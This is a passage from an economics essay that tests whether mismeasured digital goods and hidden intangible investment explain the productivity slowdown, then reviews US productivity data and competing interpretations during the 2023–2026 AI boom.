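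Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow's method gives a much larger figure because it counts the value of the time people spend online as well as the money. Syverson applied it generously, valuing 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, or about $86,300 a year. Adding disposable income of $42,100 gives $128,400 per person, and the top estimate puts the internet's surplus at 3 percent of that, or about $3,850. Multiplying this by the number of people with broadband and subtracting the surplus that existed in 2004 leaves $842 billion, just under a third of the missing output.

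Later valuations of search engines make this test look less decisive. At $17,500 a year, search alone would be worth more than twice the missing $8,400 per person. But Americans already had search engines and email in 2004, so only the increase in their value since then could help explain the slowdown. Facebook is a better test because it launched that year, and the median user valued it at $48 a month, or under $600 a year. The choice experiments therefore make the level of unmeasured value look enormous, but they don't show that it grew fast enough to explain the slowdown.

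For the third test, Syverson worked out what mismeasurement would imply for the industries that supply digital technology. He included electronics manufacturers, computer systems designers and the whole information sector, from publishing to telecommunications. To account for all the missing output, their labour productivity would have to have risen by 363 percent in 11 years, or about 15 percent a year. Computer chips have improved faster than that, but the group also includes film studios and broadcasters. Even if mismeasurement explained only a third of the missing output, these industries would have to have grown several times as fast as measured.

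For his last test, Syverson compared gross domestic income with GDP. The two should be equal, because every sale is someone's income. But if firms were paying workers to make products they gave away, measured income could exceed measured output. After 2004, American income exceeded output by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year. However, the gap first appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits while labour income fell. This isn't what we would expect if firms were paying more workers to produce free goods.

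Syverson considers none of the four tests conclusive by itself, but they test different predictions, and the idea that free digital goods explain the slowdown does badly on all of them.

### Corrections that make the slowdown larger

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf corrected the American figures for the known errors they could estimate, including those in the prices of computers, communication equipment and software. They also used a broader measure of firms' investment in intangible capital, and made rough allowances for internet access, online shopping, global trade and new methods of drilling for oil and gas.

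The corrections raised estimated growth after 2004, but they raised it even more between 1995 and 2004, so the slowdown in labour productivity became slightly larger. This is mainly because computer manufacturing moved abroad. Suppose statisticians understate the growth of computer output by 10 percentage points when computers make up 2 percent of the economy. Their estimate of total growth is then 0.2 points too low. If the error rises to 12 points but computers fall to 1 percent of the economy, the effect on total growth drops to 0.12 points.

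Productivity growth also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as retailing, utilities and most of manufacturing. TFP growth slowed in about two thirds of industries. If mismeasured digital services were the main cause of the slowdown, we would expect it to be more concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure.

Byrne and colleagues deliberately leave most of the value of free services out of their corrections. Using Facebook mainly takes up the user's own time, like watching television or playing football with one's children. People value these activities, but they are not market production, and GDP did not include such activities in the 1960s either. Counting only the digital ones would make today's GDP less comparable with that of the 1960s.

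These results mostly concern the slowdown after 2004, while Vinding's argument covers growth since the 1960s. The earlier slowdown is harder to assess. The economist Zvi Griliches noted in 1994 that the post-1973 decline in American productivity growth was concentrated in industries whose output is poorly measured. Part of that decline may be a statistical error, although free online services can't have caused a slowdown that began in the 1970s.

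### What happens when prices collapse

The objections so far concern whether statisticians calculate real GDP correctly. John Wentworth, a writer on AI, questions whether it is the right measure. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), he observes that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. Yet an ordinary desk now holds a laptop and a phone that can show maps of the whole country and play almost any song. He thinks the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income in 1960, if it had been possible at all.

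Wentworth explains the small increase with an economy that produces 3 units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units. Output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows by a factor of only 1.36 at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. The cheaper brass becomes, the less its extra production counts. He concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and that its smooth growth is almost no evidence of whether progress in AI will be smooth.

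Readers commenting on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* objected that many countries no longer calculate long-run growth at one year's prices. The United States switched in 1996 to chain-weighting, which compares each year with the next using prices from both, then links the results. In the apples and brass example, chain-weighting gives growth by a factor of about 2.0. The next table extends the example to a case where brass gets ten times cheaper and five times more plentiful every year, while apples stay the same.

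| Year | Brass production | Brass as a share of spending | Chain-weighted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% | |
| 1 | 15 | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 375 | 11% | 41% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 6% | 23% |

Brass-making improves at a constant, very fast rate, yet GDP growth falls every year. This supports Wentworth's claim that GDP can grow slowly even while a technology improves very fast. But growth is not smooth, since GDP grows 102 percent in the first year. A sudden advance in goods that make up a large share of spending would be obvious in GDP, at least until their share shrank. Wentworth accepts that chain-weighted GDP shows strong growth for a few years when a single industry booms.

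Another commenter argued that GDP is right to give cheap goods less weight. Nobody can buy wine made in 2058 today, so its price is effectively infinite. In 2058 it will cost a few dollars, but nobody would call that price drop an economic revolution. GDP should weight goods by how much people value having more of them, and the billionth transistor does less for people than the first thousand did. Market prices reflect this fairly well over short periods, but over long periods they don't add up to a reliable measure of how much better off people are.

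This is a good answer if GDP is supposed to measure what people gain. It doesn't fully answer Wentworth, who wants to know how quickly technology could change, and it doesn't settle whether GDP would reflect that.

### New goods after full automation

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) that GDP could grow slowly even after machines can do everything.

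In his example, an economy makes one good and produces 2 percent more of it each year. Then an invention automates all production and makes a second good possible. For the next 14 years, the economy gets 30 percent better at making both goods each year. People already have enough of the old good, so they spend the gains on the new one, until it takes up 66 of every 67 dollars spent. Progress on the new good then stops, while production of the old good starts to double every year. Because the old good accounts for only a sixty-seventh of spending, GDP grows by just 1.5 percent a year, less than before the invention.

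Without the new good, GDP would have doubled every year. People are much better off with it, but measured growth is far lower. Even so, part of the explosion in this example shows up in GDP, which grows at Tom Davidson's 30 percent threshold for 14 years. The economy becomes about 67 times as large before growth slows.

Jess Riedel, who debated the post with Trammell, thought the result came from the preferences Trammell had assumed, not from automation. If people were always going to want the second good once they had enough of the first, growth would slow with or without full automation, and the past would remain a reasonable guide. Trammell replied that the technology behind full automation would probably also create products that people would never otherwise have made, with quite different rates of progress. He would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the general speed-up, and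 thought it might just as easily add to growth.

In his latest and more ambitious version, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, even though nobody has less food than before and everyone now has music as well.

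A survey like the ones behind GDP-B wouldn't solve this. It could measure what people gained when string quartets first appeared, but GDP growth would still be an average of each good's growth, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell shows that this average tracks well-being reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer ones. But a billionaire spends a much smaller share of his budget on food than a poor person does.

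Trammell tentatively suggests that new goods also help explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since birth rates fell. Before then, economies mostly used their extra output to feed more people, so they produced more of the same things. Since then, each kind of good has become abundant and lost its share of spending to something newer and scarcer. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are effectively unlimited, for instance, but people spend their money on new books. If this is right, the growth rate could have stayed flat without any decline in the power of technology. However, Trammell hasn't tested the idea against the growth record, and other explanations, such as slower workforce growth, also fit it.

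Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, and that robots building robots could then raise GDP growth to millions of times its present rate. But he gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will permanently hold growth to no more than ten times today's rate. Even if nothing does, he gives a one in four chance that growth will peak at or below that level. World growth is now about 3 percent, so together these estimates imply only about a 50 percent chance that it will ever exceed roughly the 30 percent threshold.

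### Which explosion?

Wentworth and Trammell give good reasons to distinguish an explosion in technology from an explosion in GDP. Machines could multiply the supply of everything people now buy, yet GDP could still grow slowly as people shifted their spending to new goods whose supply grew more slowly. Slow GDP growth since the 1960s is therefore weaker evidence about the power of machines than Vinding assumes.

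The same reasoning makes explosive GDP growth *less* likely. If new and cheap goods held down measured growth in the past, they could do so again. Someone who dismisses the slowdown because GDP doesn't capture technological revolutions therefore can't assume that the next one will show up in GDP as world output growing by 30 percent a year.

A forecaster could respond by predicting a technological explosion and making no claim about GDP. But that prediction needs another measure, or no evidence could count against it. Trammell suggests energy consumption as a measure of how fast an economy uses up natural resources. For welfare, he prefers an index that he and Charles Jones developed, based on interest rates and the value people place on avoiding a risk of death. Vinding expects energy to remain a bottleneck, which would make energy use a demanding test of an explosion.

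Wentworth's reading of GDP also partly supports Vinding. If real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, its slow growth is evidence that rapid progress has stayed within a few industries. His example is housing, where most American builders still use concrete foundations, timber frames and plywood, much as they did in the second half of the twentieth century. He accepts that growth has slowed because information technology is now almost the only field making rapid progress, whereas a century ago nearly every major industry was. Vinding's many-bottlenecks model predicts something close to this.

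## Unmeasured business investment in software and reorganisation

Besides free digital goods, GDP leaves out many assets that firms build for their own use. A shop chain that installs a new ordering system has to clean up its customer records, train its staff and redesign its warehouses. The results may be useful for years, so they are intangible capital (lasting assets without physical form). Statisticians count software, research and development (R&D) and artistic works as investment, but treat most spending on data, training and reorganisation as a running cost.

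If a new technology requires a lot of unmeasured investment, official figures understate output while firms are building the assets and overstate productivity growth once the assets start to raise output. Slow measured growth in the computer era might then partly reflect investment that the official figures left out.

### A firm that diverts a tenth of its workers

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the example of a firm that wants its customers to order online. Its staff can't produce goods for sale while they are developing the ordering system and teaching customers to use it.

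Suppose the firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In year 1, ten of them build the system instead. In year 2 they return to making goods, and the system adds 11 units of output before it becomes obsolete. The firm gives up 10 units of output and gains 11, a return of 10 percent.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 100 | 90 | 111 |
| Hidden investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
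| True output | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| Measured growth of output per worker | | −10% | +23% |
| True growth of output per worker | | 0% | +11% |

In year 1 the firm appears to have become 10 percent less productive, although its workers produced as much as ever. In year 2 it appears to improve by 23 percent, when the true figure is 11 percent. All of that 11 percent comes from the system, which is capital, so it isn't growth in total factor productivity (TFP). A statistician who doesn't know about the system would record a fall in TFP and then a large rise, although TFP hadn't changed. On a graph, the error first dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly like a letter J, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call the pattern the productivity J-curve.

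The statistics correctly show output per worker rising from 100 to 111 over the two years, and their only error is in the timing of that growth.

If the firm instead kept ten workers building a new system every year, it would sell 90 units in year 1 and 101 in every later year. True output would be 111 from year 2 onwards. Statisticians would always miss 10 units, but after year 2 they would measure growth correctly. For measured growth to stay below true growth, the firm would have to divert more workers each year.

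### When hidden investment distorts growth

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues derive an equation for the error. For a single type of capital, such as software, it is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (growth of I − growth of K)

I is the quantity of software that firms add in a year, z is its price and Y is total output, so zI/Y is recorded software investment as a share of output. K is the stock of software that firms already have. λ is what a unit of software is worth to a firm once it is working, including the training and reorganisation that go with it. There is no unmeasured investment if λ/z is 1, but if it is 10, each dollar of recorded investment comes with nine dollars of unmeasured investment.

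The last bracket contains a difference because hidden investment causes two opposite errors in measured productivity growth. When hidden investment grows, statisticians miss some output growth, so their estimate is too low. When the stock of hidden capital grows, they miss some input growth and attribute its effect on output to productivity, so their estimate is too high. The errors cancel if investment and the stock grow at the same rate, as they eventually do with a mature technology.

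Suppose software investment is 2 percent of output and λ/z is 10. Hidden investment is then 18 percent of measured output. If software investment grows by 8 percent a year and the stock by 5 percent, measured TFP growth is too low by 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 3 percent while the stock still grows by 5 percent, measured TFP growth is too high by 0.36 points.

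### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate λ/z from stock-market values. Investors who buy a company also get its data and its way of working, so they should be willing to pay for them. Suppose a company has $10 million of computers and $100 million of other recorded assets, and investors value it, including its debts, at $200 million. That is $90 million more than its recorded assets. If companies with more computers consistently show this kind of gap, it suggests that each dollar of computers comes with nine dollars of hidden assets.

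For R&D, they compared the market values and accumulated research spending of listed American companies from 1961 to 2017. An extra dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one extra dollar of market value, and an extra dollar of R&D with two or three. They had no comparable company data for computers, so their main calculations use $10 of market value per dollar of computer capital, relying on an earlier estimate of about $12 by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. That estimate has a standard error of about $4, so its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly $4 to $20.

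The method assumes that investors price companies correctly and that the excess value reflects productive assets. But a company without serious rivals can be worth far more than its assets because it can charge high prices. If companies that use many computers also tend to have more market power, the method counts monopoly profit as hidden capital. The estimates for R&D also varied widely from year to year as the stock market rose and fell, although the usefulness of old research presumably changed much less.

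### A larger boom and a larger slowdown

The 2018 paper gives these results for the years up to 2016, with λ/z set at 10 for hardware and software:

| Type of investment | True TFP compared with measured TFP | Error in measured TFP growth at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | Almost the same | Almost none |
| Computer hardware | 4.4 percent higher | About 0.2 points too high |
| Software | 18.2 percent higher | 0.86 points too low |

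R&D makes almost no difference. Firms have invested in it steadily for decades, so the two errors cancel. Hardware had reached the later part of the J-curve, since investment in it had slowed, while software investment was still growing quickly.

The published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), puts true TFP 15.9 percent above the official measure at the end of 2017, after adjusting for hardware and software together. The 2018 version's figure for the same date, which included R&D, was 22 percent. A revision this large is a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution.

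The earlier version of the paper also tests whether hidden investment explains the productivity slowdown after 2004. The table gives growth in percent a year:

| TFP growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–17 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Including hidden investment | 2.53 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

Counting unmeasured investment raises growth in both periods, but it makes the slowdown larger, because this investment grew faster during the boom of the late 1990s than afterwards. To remove the slowdown, statisticians would need to have missed 2.13 percentage points of annual growth after 2004, nearly five times the 0.45 points in the table.

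Brynjolfsson and his colleagues point out that they hold λ/z constant. If each dollar of software required more training and reorganisation after 2004 than before, the true slowdown would be smaller than they calculate. That is possible, but they don't estimate any such increase.

The timing also makes it hard to use the J-curve against Vinding. The errors for hardware and software became noticeable only in the 1990s, so they can't explain the slow productivity growth from 1973 to 1995, or the fall in world growth that was nearly over by the 1980s. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues present Solow's 1987 remark as an example of a J-curve, but by their own estimates there was little hidden investment in computers at the time.

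### Software's contribution since 2017

The official accounts already include some intangible investment, and its contribution to growth has risen. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Imperial College London and three other institutions, estimates how much software has added to American labour productivity growth through two separate effects.

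The production effect comes from software companies becoming more efficient. It equals TFP growth in the software industries multiplied by those industries' share of output. The use effect comes from workers throughout the economy having more software to work with. It equals the growth of software capital per hour worked multiplied by that capital's share of income, as is usual in growth accounting. Bontadini and colleagues count research on software as part of software capital, because much of the cost of developing AI models appears as such research.

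| 2017–24 | Share of the business economy | Growth, % a year | Contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production effect | 6.3% of output | 5.6 | 0.37 |
| Use effect | 6.9% of income | Nearly 10 | 0.67 |

The two effects add up to about 1 percentage point, half of the 2.0 percent average growth in output per hour from 2017 to 2024. From 2012 to 2017, output per hour grew by 0.8 percent a year and software contributed 0.4 points. Productivity growth rose by 1.2 points between the two periods, and software accounts for 0.6 points of that increase.

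But software already accounted for about half of growth in the earlier, slower period. The contribution from everything else also rose by 0.6 percentage points, so software's share of the acceleration was no larger than its share of the earlier growth.

Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI is already visible in these figures. They start the later period in 2017 because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But most of the software they count has little to do with AI. In 2022, American companies spent about eight times as much of their own money on software research as on AI research, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Bontadini and colleagues accept that it would take further research to establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

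The longer record doesn't fit easily with Vinding's claim of diminishing returns. Oliner and Sichel estimate that growth in software capital added 0.09 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1974 to 1990 and 0.27 points from 1996 to 1999. The comparable figure for 2017 to 2024 is 0.67. Overall productivity growth went up and down over this period, but software's contribution rose more than sevenfold, mainly because software's share of business income grew from 0.8 to 6.9 percent. Firms were paying for much more software, so the figures don't show that each dollar spent on it achieved more.

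### What the Imperial College paper projects

To project AI's long-run effect, Bontadini and colleagues divide the economy into an upstream part that produces intangible assets, such as software, designs and marketing, and a downstream part that uses them. They assume that AI makes upstream TFP grow faster than TFP in the rest of the economy. The long-run gain is:

extra productivity growth = (s × d) + (s ÷ labour's share of income) × d

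Here s is the upstream share of the economy and d is the extra upstream TFP growth, in percentage points a year. The first term is the production effect, and the second is the use effect, which arises because firms use more intangible assets as those assets get cheaper.

For the United States, s is 0.15, d is 2.5 points and labour's share is 0.6. The production effect is then 0.375 points and the use effect 0.625, so AI adds 1 point a year. For Europe, with s at 0.10 and d at 1 point, AI adds about 0.3 points a year. Europe's figures are lower because software has added less to productivity growth there. From 2015 to 2019 it added 0.47 points a year in the United States, but only about 0.2 points in a group of ten EU countries.

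The American value of d is generous. From 2012 to 2017, TFP grew 2.1 points a year faster in the software industries than in business as a whole, and after 2017 it grew 4.7 points faster. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole 2.6-point increase to generative AI, and then assume that AI will help marketing and design as much as they think it helped software. But they leave out any effect of AI on how science is done, which people who expect a growth explosion think will produce most of the gains.

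They expect AI to raise growth sooner than steam power did because the industry that produces it is already large. Between 1760 and 1800, steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because engines were a small part of the economy. Steam-engine production did not reach 4 percent of GDP until the 1860s, a share that software production has reached in some countries.

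The projection is far from a growth explosion. With the American values for s and labour's share, d would have to be 75 points a year to add 30 points to productivity growth. But this isn't evidence that an explosion won't happen, because the formula describes an economy that has settled into steady growth and wouldn't predict an explosion even if one were coming.

### How large would hidden investment have to be?

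The 2018 J-curve paper includes a rough test of whether unmeasured investment in AI could explain slower growth. American GDP grew by 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17 percent from 2010 to 2017. The difference of 0.55 points was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so they would need $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment for each recorded dollar to account for the difference. That seems plausible if each dollar invested in computers comes with nine dollars of unmeasured investment. Chicago Booth reports the result as a sign that AI-related investment may account for 0.55 percent of "lost" output in 2017.

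However, $107 billion explains only one year of slower growth. To lower growth by 0.55 points every year, hidden investment would have to rise by roughly another $107 billion each year. By 2017 it would have been roughly $750 billion a year higher than in 2010, about 20 to 30 times all recorded corporate investment in AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues themselves doubt that AI explains much of the gap before 2017.

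Explaining the whole productivity slowdown would take far more hidden investment. They put the output missing by the end of 2017 at $3.46 trillion, or about 17 percent of GDP. Annual hidden investment would need to have risen by at least that much since 2004. For comparison, Bontadini and colleagues put all American intangible investment, including the software and research that GDP already counts, at about 18 percent of market-sector output (roughly, the output of private business).

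There is some direct evidence that firms invest heavily in things the national accounts leave out. In a survey of about 400 British firms, the time staff spent collecting, organising and analysing data implied investment in data of around 10 percent of market-sector output, compared with about 4 percent for software. New international accounting rules will require statisticians to count data as an asset, but countries have not yet adopted them.

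Even this investment is too small to explain the slowdown. Suppose British firms' investment in data had risen from nothing in 2004 to 10 percent of output in 2023, and the national accounts had missed all of it. Measured output growth would have been too low by about 0.5 percentage points a year, less than half the average slowdown of 1.2 points that Syverson found across 30 countries. The true error must be smaller, because firms were already collecting data in 2004 and the figures for software and research include some of this work.

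The same arithmetic limits how long a growth explosion could stay hidden. If true output grew by 30 percent a year while GDP grew by 3 percent, unmeasured investment would make up half of all output after three years. Firms could hardly put half of their output into data, training and reorganisation without anyone noticing.

### Has the later rise arrived?

Productivity growth had still not recovered by late 2022. Syverson (2022), in a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, said the slowdown in rich countries had lasted more than 15 years and had affected 27 of 32 OECD members. Australian productivity growth, for instance, fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 percent in 2005–21.

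American productivity growth has since improved, averaging 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, but this may not be the start of the payoff that the J-curve account predicts. On that account, the statistics overstate growth only once investment grows more slowly than the stock of capital. American spending on software research grew by 15.5 percent a year from 2017 to 2023, before adjusting for inflation, so there is little sign that investment had slowed that much. The recovery may instead reflect real gains, including gains from software that statisticians already count.

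If the slowdown lasts well beyond the years of heavy investment, that is evidence that the hidden assets are worth little. A defender of the J-curve who ignored this could count any growth figure as support, taking slow growth as a sign that firms were still investing and fast growth as a sign that the investment was paying off. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*, in which the same three economists set out their view, comes close to doing this with the claim that the slowdown "says nothing about future productivity growth", which is stronger than their own model supports.

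To avoid this, anyone who uses the J-curve to explain slow growth should estimate the hidden investment from something other than the missing growth, such as staff surveys or the wages of people who build data systems. They should also say in advance how long the investment phase will last. This phase should be fairly short for AI. Bontadini and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that firms can adopt AI through software updates on computers they already own, without building new industries first. In one survey, 78 percent of organisations reported using AI in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Anyone who accepts this argument can't also claim that AI needs the 25 years that electric motors did.

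The clearest test will come when investment in software and AI levels off. If it grows more slowly than the existing stock for five years, measured TFP should grow faster in the industries that had invested most in software, data and training than in otherwise similar industries that had invested little. Comparing industries matters because a recession or an energy shock could hide the gain in the national figures. If the heavy investors do no better than the others, the J-curve account is wrong about this technology, and most of the supposed hidden investment was an ordinary cost.

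## The US economy during the AI boom of 2023 to 2026

American productivity growth has stopped falling. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures that the news agency ANI (2026) reported on 5 November. newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on the same figures, adds that 2.2 percent is also the average since 1947. A return to the average is far from an explosion, but sceptics can no longer cite a continuing decline in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

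These years are a better test of the gradual version of the explosion hypothesis than the 1980s were, because machines have begun to write, program and answer questions in addition to calculating. If that version is right, growth should be rising by now. It has risen a little, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

### One good quarter

In the third quarter of 2026 productivity rose by about 0.9 percent, an annualised rate of 3.6 percent. Output grew at an annualised 3.7 percent and hours worked at 0.1 percent. Mutikani (2026), in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, reports that economists had expected productivity to grow at 2.8 percent, and warns that the quarterly figures are volatile. Over the whole year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1 percent (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026).

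Productivity growth had looked even better in the third quarter of 2025, when the BLS put it at an annualised 4.9 percent, the fastest in two years. Reuters' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) said it was "likely fuelled" by a boom in AI spending. But growth over the year to that quarter was only 1.9 percent. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the BLS had cut its annualised figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. In November the BLS raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

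In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row, starting in the spring of 2024, and left its output estimates unchanged. Together with a new quarter of data, these revisions raised the estimate of average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. This increased the improvement over the 2007 to 2019 average from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

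There is even less sign of a boom in total factor productivity (TFP). In the BLS series on the St. Louis Fed's FRED page *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, TFP grew by 3.9 percent in 2021, fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, then grew by 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Growth averaged about 1.4 percent over the two years up to ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and 1.3 percent over the next three. The recovery from the pandemic inflates the first average, so the comparison slightly understates any effect of AI. But of those three later years, growth was slowest in 2025, when far more people were using AI than in 2023.

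*Economic Growth and the AI Revolution* finds that TFP has grown 0.4 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than between 2007 and 2019, though more slowly than in the early 2000s. It finds no clear break that could be attributed to AI.

According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, capital by 2.7 percent and labour input, which counts both hours and skills, by 1.1 percent. Capital and labour combined grew by 1.7 percent, which implies that capital's weight was about three eighths. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage points of growth, labour 0.7 and TFP 0.8, which sum to slightly less than 2.6 because of rounding. AI could have contributed through either capital or TFP. Output growth of 2.6 percent is consistent with a modest effect from AI, but a large one would mean that the rest of the economy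 had nearly stopped improving.

### Has AI's effect become visible?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the productivity J-curve, thinks the effect is now visible. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Revised payroll figures had just shown that firms employed about 400,000 fewer people than first reported, while output was still growing strongly. He took this as a sign that companies had finished much of their investment in AI and were starting to benefit from it.

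The downward revision to hours supports the first half of his argument, since the same output from fewer hours means higher productivity, but it doesn't show why firms needed fewer hours. American employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, after about 2 million in 2024. Reuters reports that economists blamed the slowdown on trade and immigration policies, which had reduced both the demand for workers and their supply. It also reports that firms investing heavily in AI were unsure how many people they would need.

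A shortage of workers can raise output per hour without any new technology. If a warehouse has ten forklifts and twelve drivers, and two drivers leave, the remaining ten no longer have to wait for a machine. Growth accounting gives a rough estimate for the whole economy. If capital has a weight of three eighths and keeps growing as before, each percentage point drop in the growth of hours worked adds about 0.4 points to the growth of output per hour. So a drop in immigration could produce part of the pattern Brynjolfsson describes.

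His estimate for 2025 also looks high compared with the later accounts, in which output rose 1.5 points faster than labour input that year. The two measures differ because labour input also rises when workers become more skilled, but the difference is normally a few tenths of a point.

### Spare workers and busier machines

The economist Philip Luck makes the opposite case in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He starts from the same acceleration in labour productivity, which grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 percent a year after 2022. Luck attributes most of the increase to firms letting go of workers they had kept through 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover.

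Economists call this labour hoarding. Suppose a restaurant chain has 100 cooks but only enough customers for 97. It keeps all of them because finding and training new cooks later would be expensive. When it lets three go, it serves as many meals as before, so output per cook rises by 3 percent. The gain is real, but it happens only once and doesn't come from technology.

CSIS finds that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than it had between 2013 and 2019, while output grew at almost the same rate. The slowdown in labour is large enough to explain the whole increase in TFP growth, and removing it leaves a technology contribution slightly below zero. Capital also grew more slowly, which would be odd if firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale, unless a great deal of their investment is missing from the accounts.

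This adjustment alone can't settle the matter. If output keeps growing at the same rate while labour input grows more slowly, TFP growth rises arithmetically, whether firms shed idle cooks or bought software that did the cooks' work. Subtracting the whole effect as cyclical assumes that technology caused none of it. Luck recognises that slower growth in hours could also reflect new technology, so he compares industries.

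He uses six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on roughly two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None of them predicts which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or where productivity growth sped up through 2024. The industries that had hoarded the most labour through 2021 later saw the sharpest slowdown in hours, even after controlling for each AI measure.

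The comparison is good evidence against a large effect of AI before 2025. It provides little evidence about 2025 and 2026, because detailed industry figures stop in 2024. Luck accepts that AI may have had significant effects within firms without those effects appearing in such data yet. AI exposure is also highest in fields such as software and professional services, where output is hard to measure, so the data could miss some of the gains.

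Luck also draws on the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimates of TFP adjusted for utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. When a half-empty restaurant fills up, ordinary TFP rises because the same staff and ovens produce more meals, even though technology hasn't improved. The San Francisco Fed subtracts changes in utilisation, which it estimates mainly from the length of the working week, since people tend to work longer when firms are busy. On this measure, TFP grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent.

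Higher utilisation explains only part of the difference between those two numbers. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment or become more skilled, and TFP excludes both. In 2025 capital grew 1.6 percentage points faster than labour input. With a weight of three eighths on capital, this added about 0.6 points to growth in output per unit of labour. Some of that capital was AI servers, so the 0.07 percent leaves out any gain that AI brought through investment. It also leaves out the two stronger quarters that followed.

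The two adjustments also overlap more than Luck acknowledges. After the restaurant lets three cooks go, the other 97 have fewer idle minutes, so utilisation rises too. Correcting for utilisation may therefore remove some of the same effect as comparing hours.

A larger problem for the hoarding account is that it doesn't explain why productivity has grown faster on average since 2019. Hoarding lowers productivity while it lasts, and letting the extra workers go only restores the old level. The two effects should roughly cancel between 2019, before the hoarding began, and 2026, after most of it had presumably ended. Yet productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year over that period, 0.7 percentage points faster than in the previous cycle. Hoarding may explain why growth picked up after 2022, but it could explain the higher average since 2019 only if firms now have unusually few workers for the amount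 they produce.

The improvement isn't necessarily due to AI. The earlier cycle began with a severe financial crisis, which lowered its average, and some of the later improvement came before generative AI was in wide use. Other possible explanations include remote work, the many new businesses founded during the pandemic, and workers moving into better jobs when employers were short of staff.

In the boom from 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity jumped because hours worked fell faster than output. CSIS likens the recent period to the years after those recessions. Newmoney's figures since late 2019 broadly support this comparison, with output growing by 2.7 percent a year and hours by 0.4 percent. The early years of the personal computer resemble the recent period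 no more closely than the 1995 to 2000 boom does, because hours were still rising then.

The latest figures are less clear. In the third quarter of 2026, hours hardly changed, and faster output growth accounted for nearly all of the improvement in productivity. If output keeps growing at 3.7 percent, the comparison with 2009 will no longer hold.

Hoarding can't raise productivity growth for long. An extra 1.1 points a year for three years adds up to just over 3 percent, so on Luck's account firms must have had about 3 percent more workers than they needed in 2021. If productivity is still growing by more than 2 percent a year in 2028, hoarding will be a poor explanation, because firms will have few spare workers left. The federal budget also depends on whether the faster growth lasts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the budget, included a gain from AI in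 its projections for the first time. Luck calculates that if the faster growth proves temporary, federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast.

### Britain and the euro area

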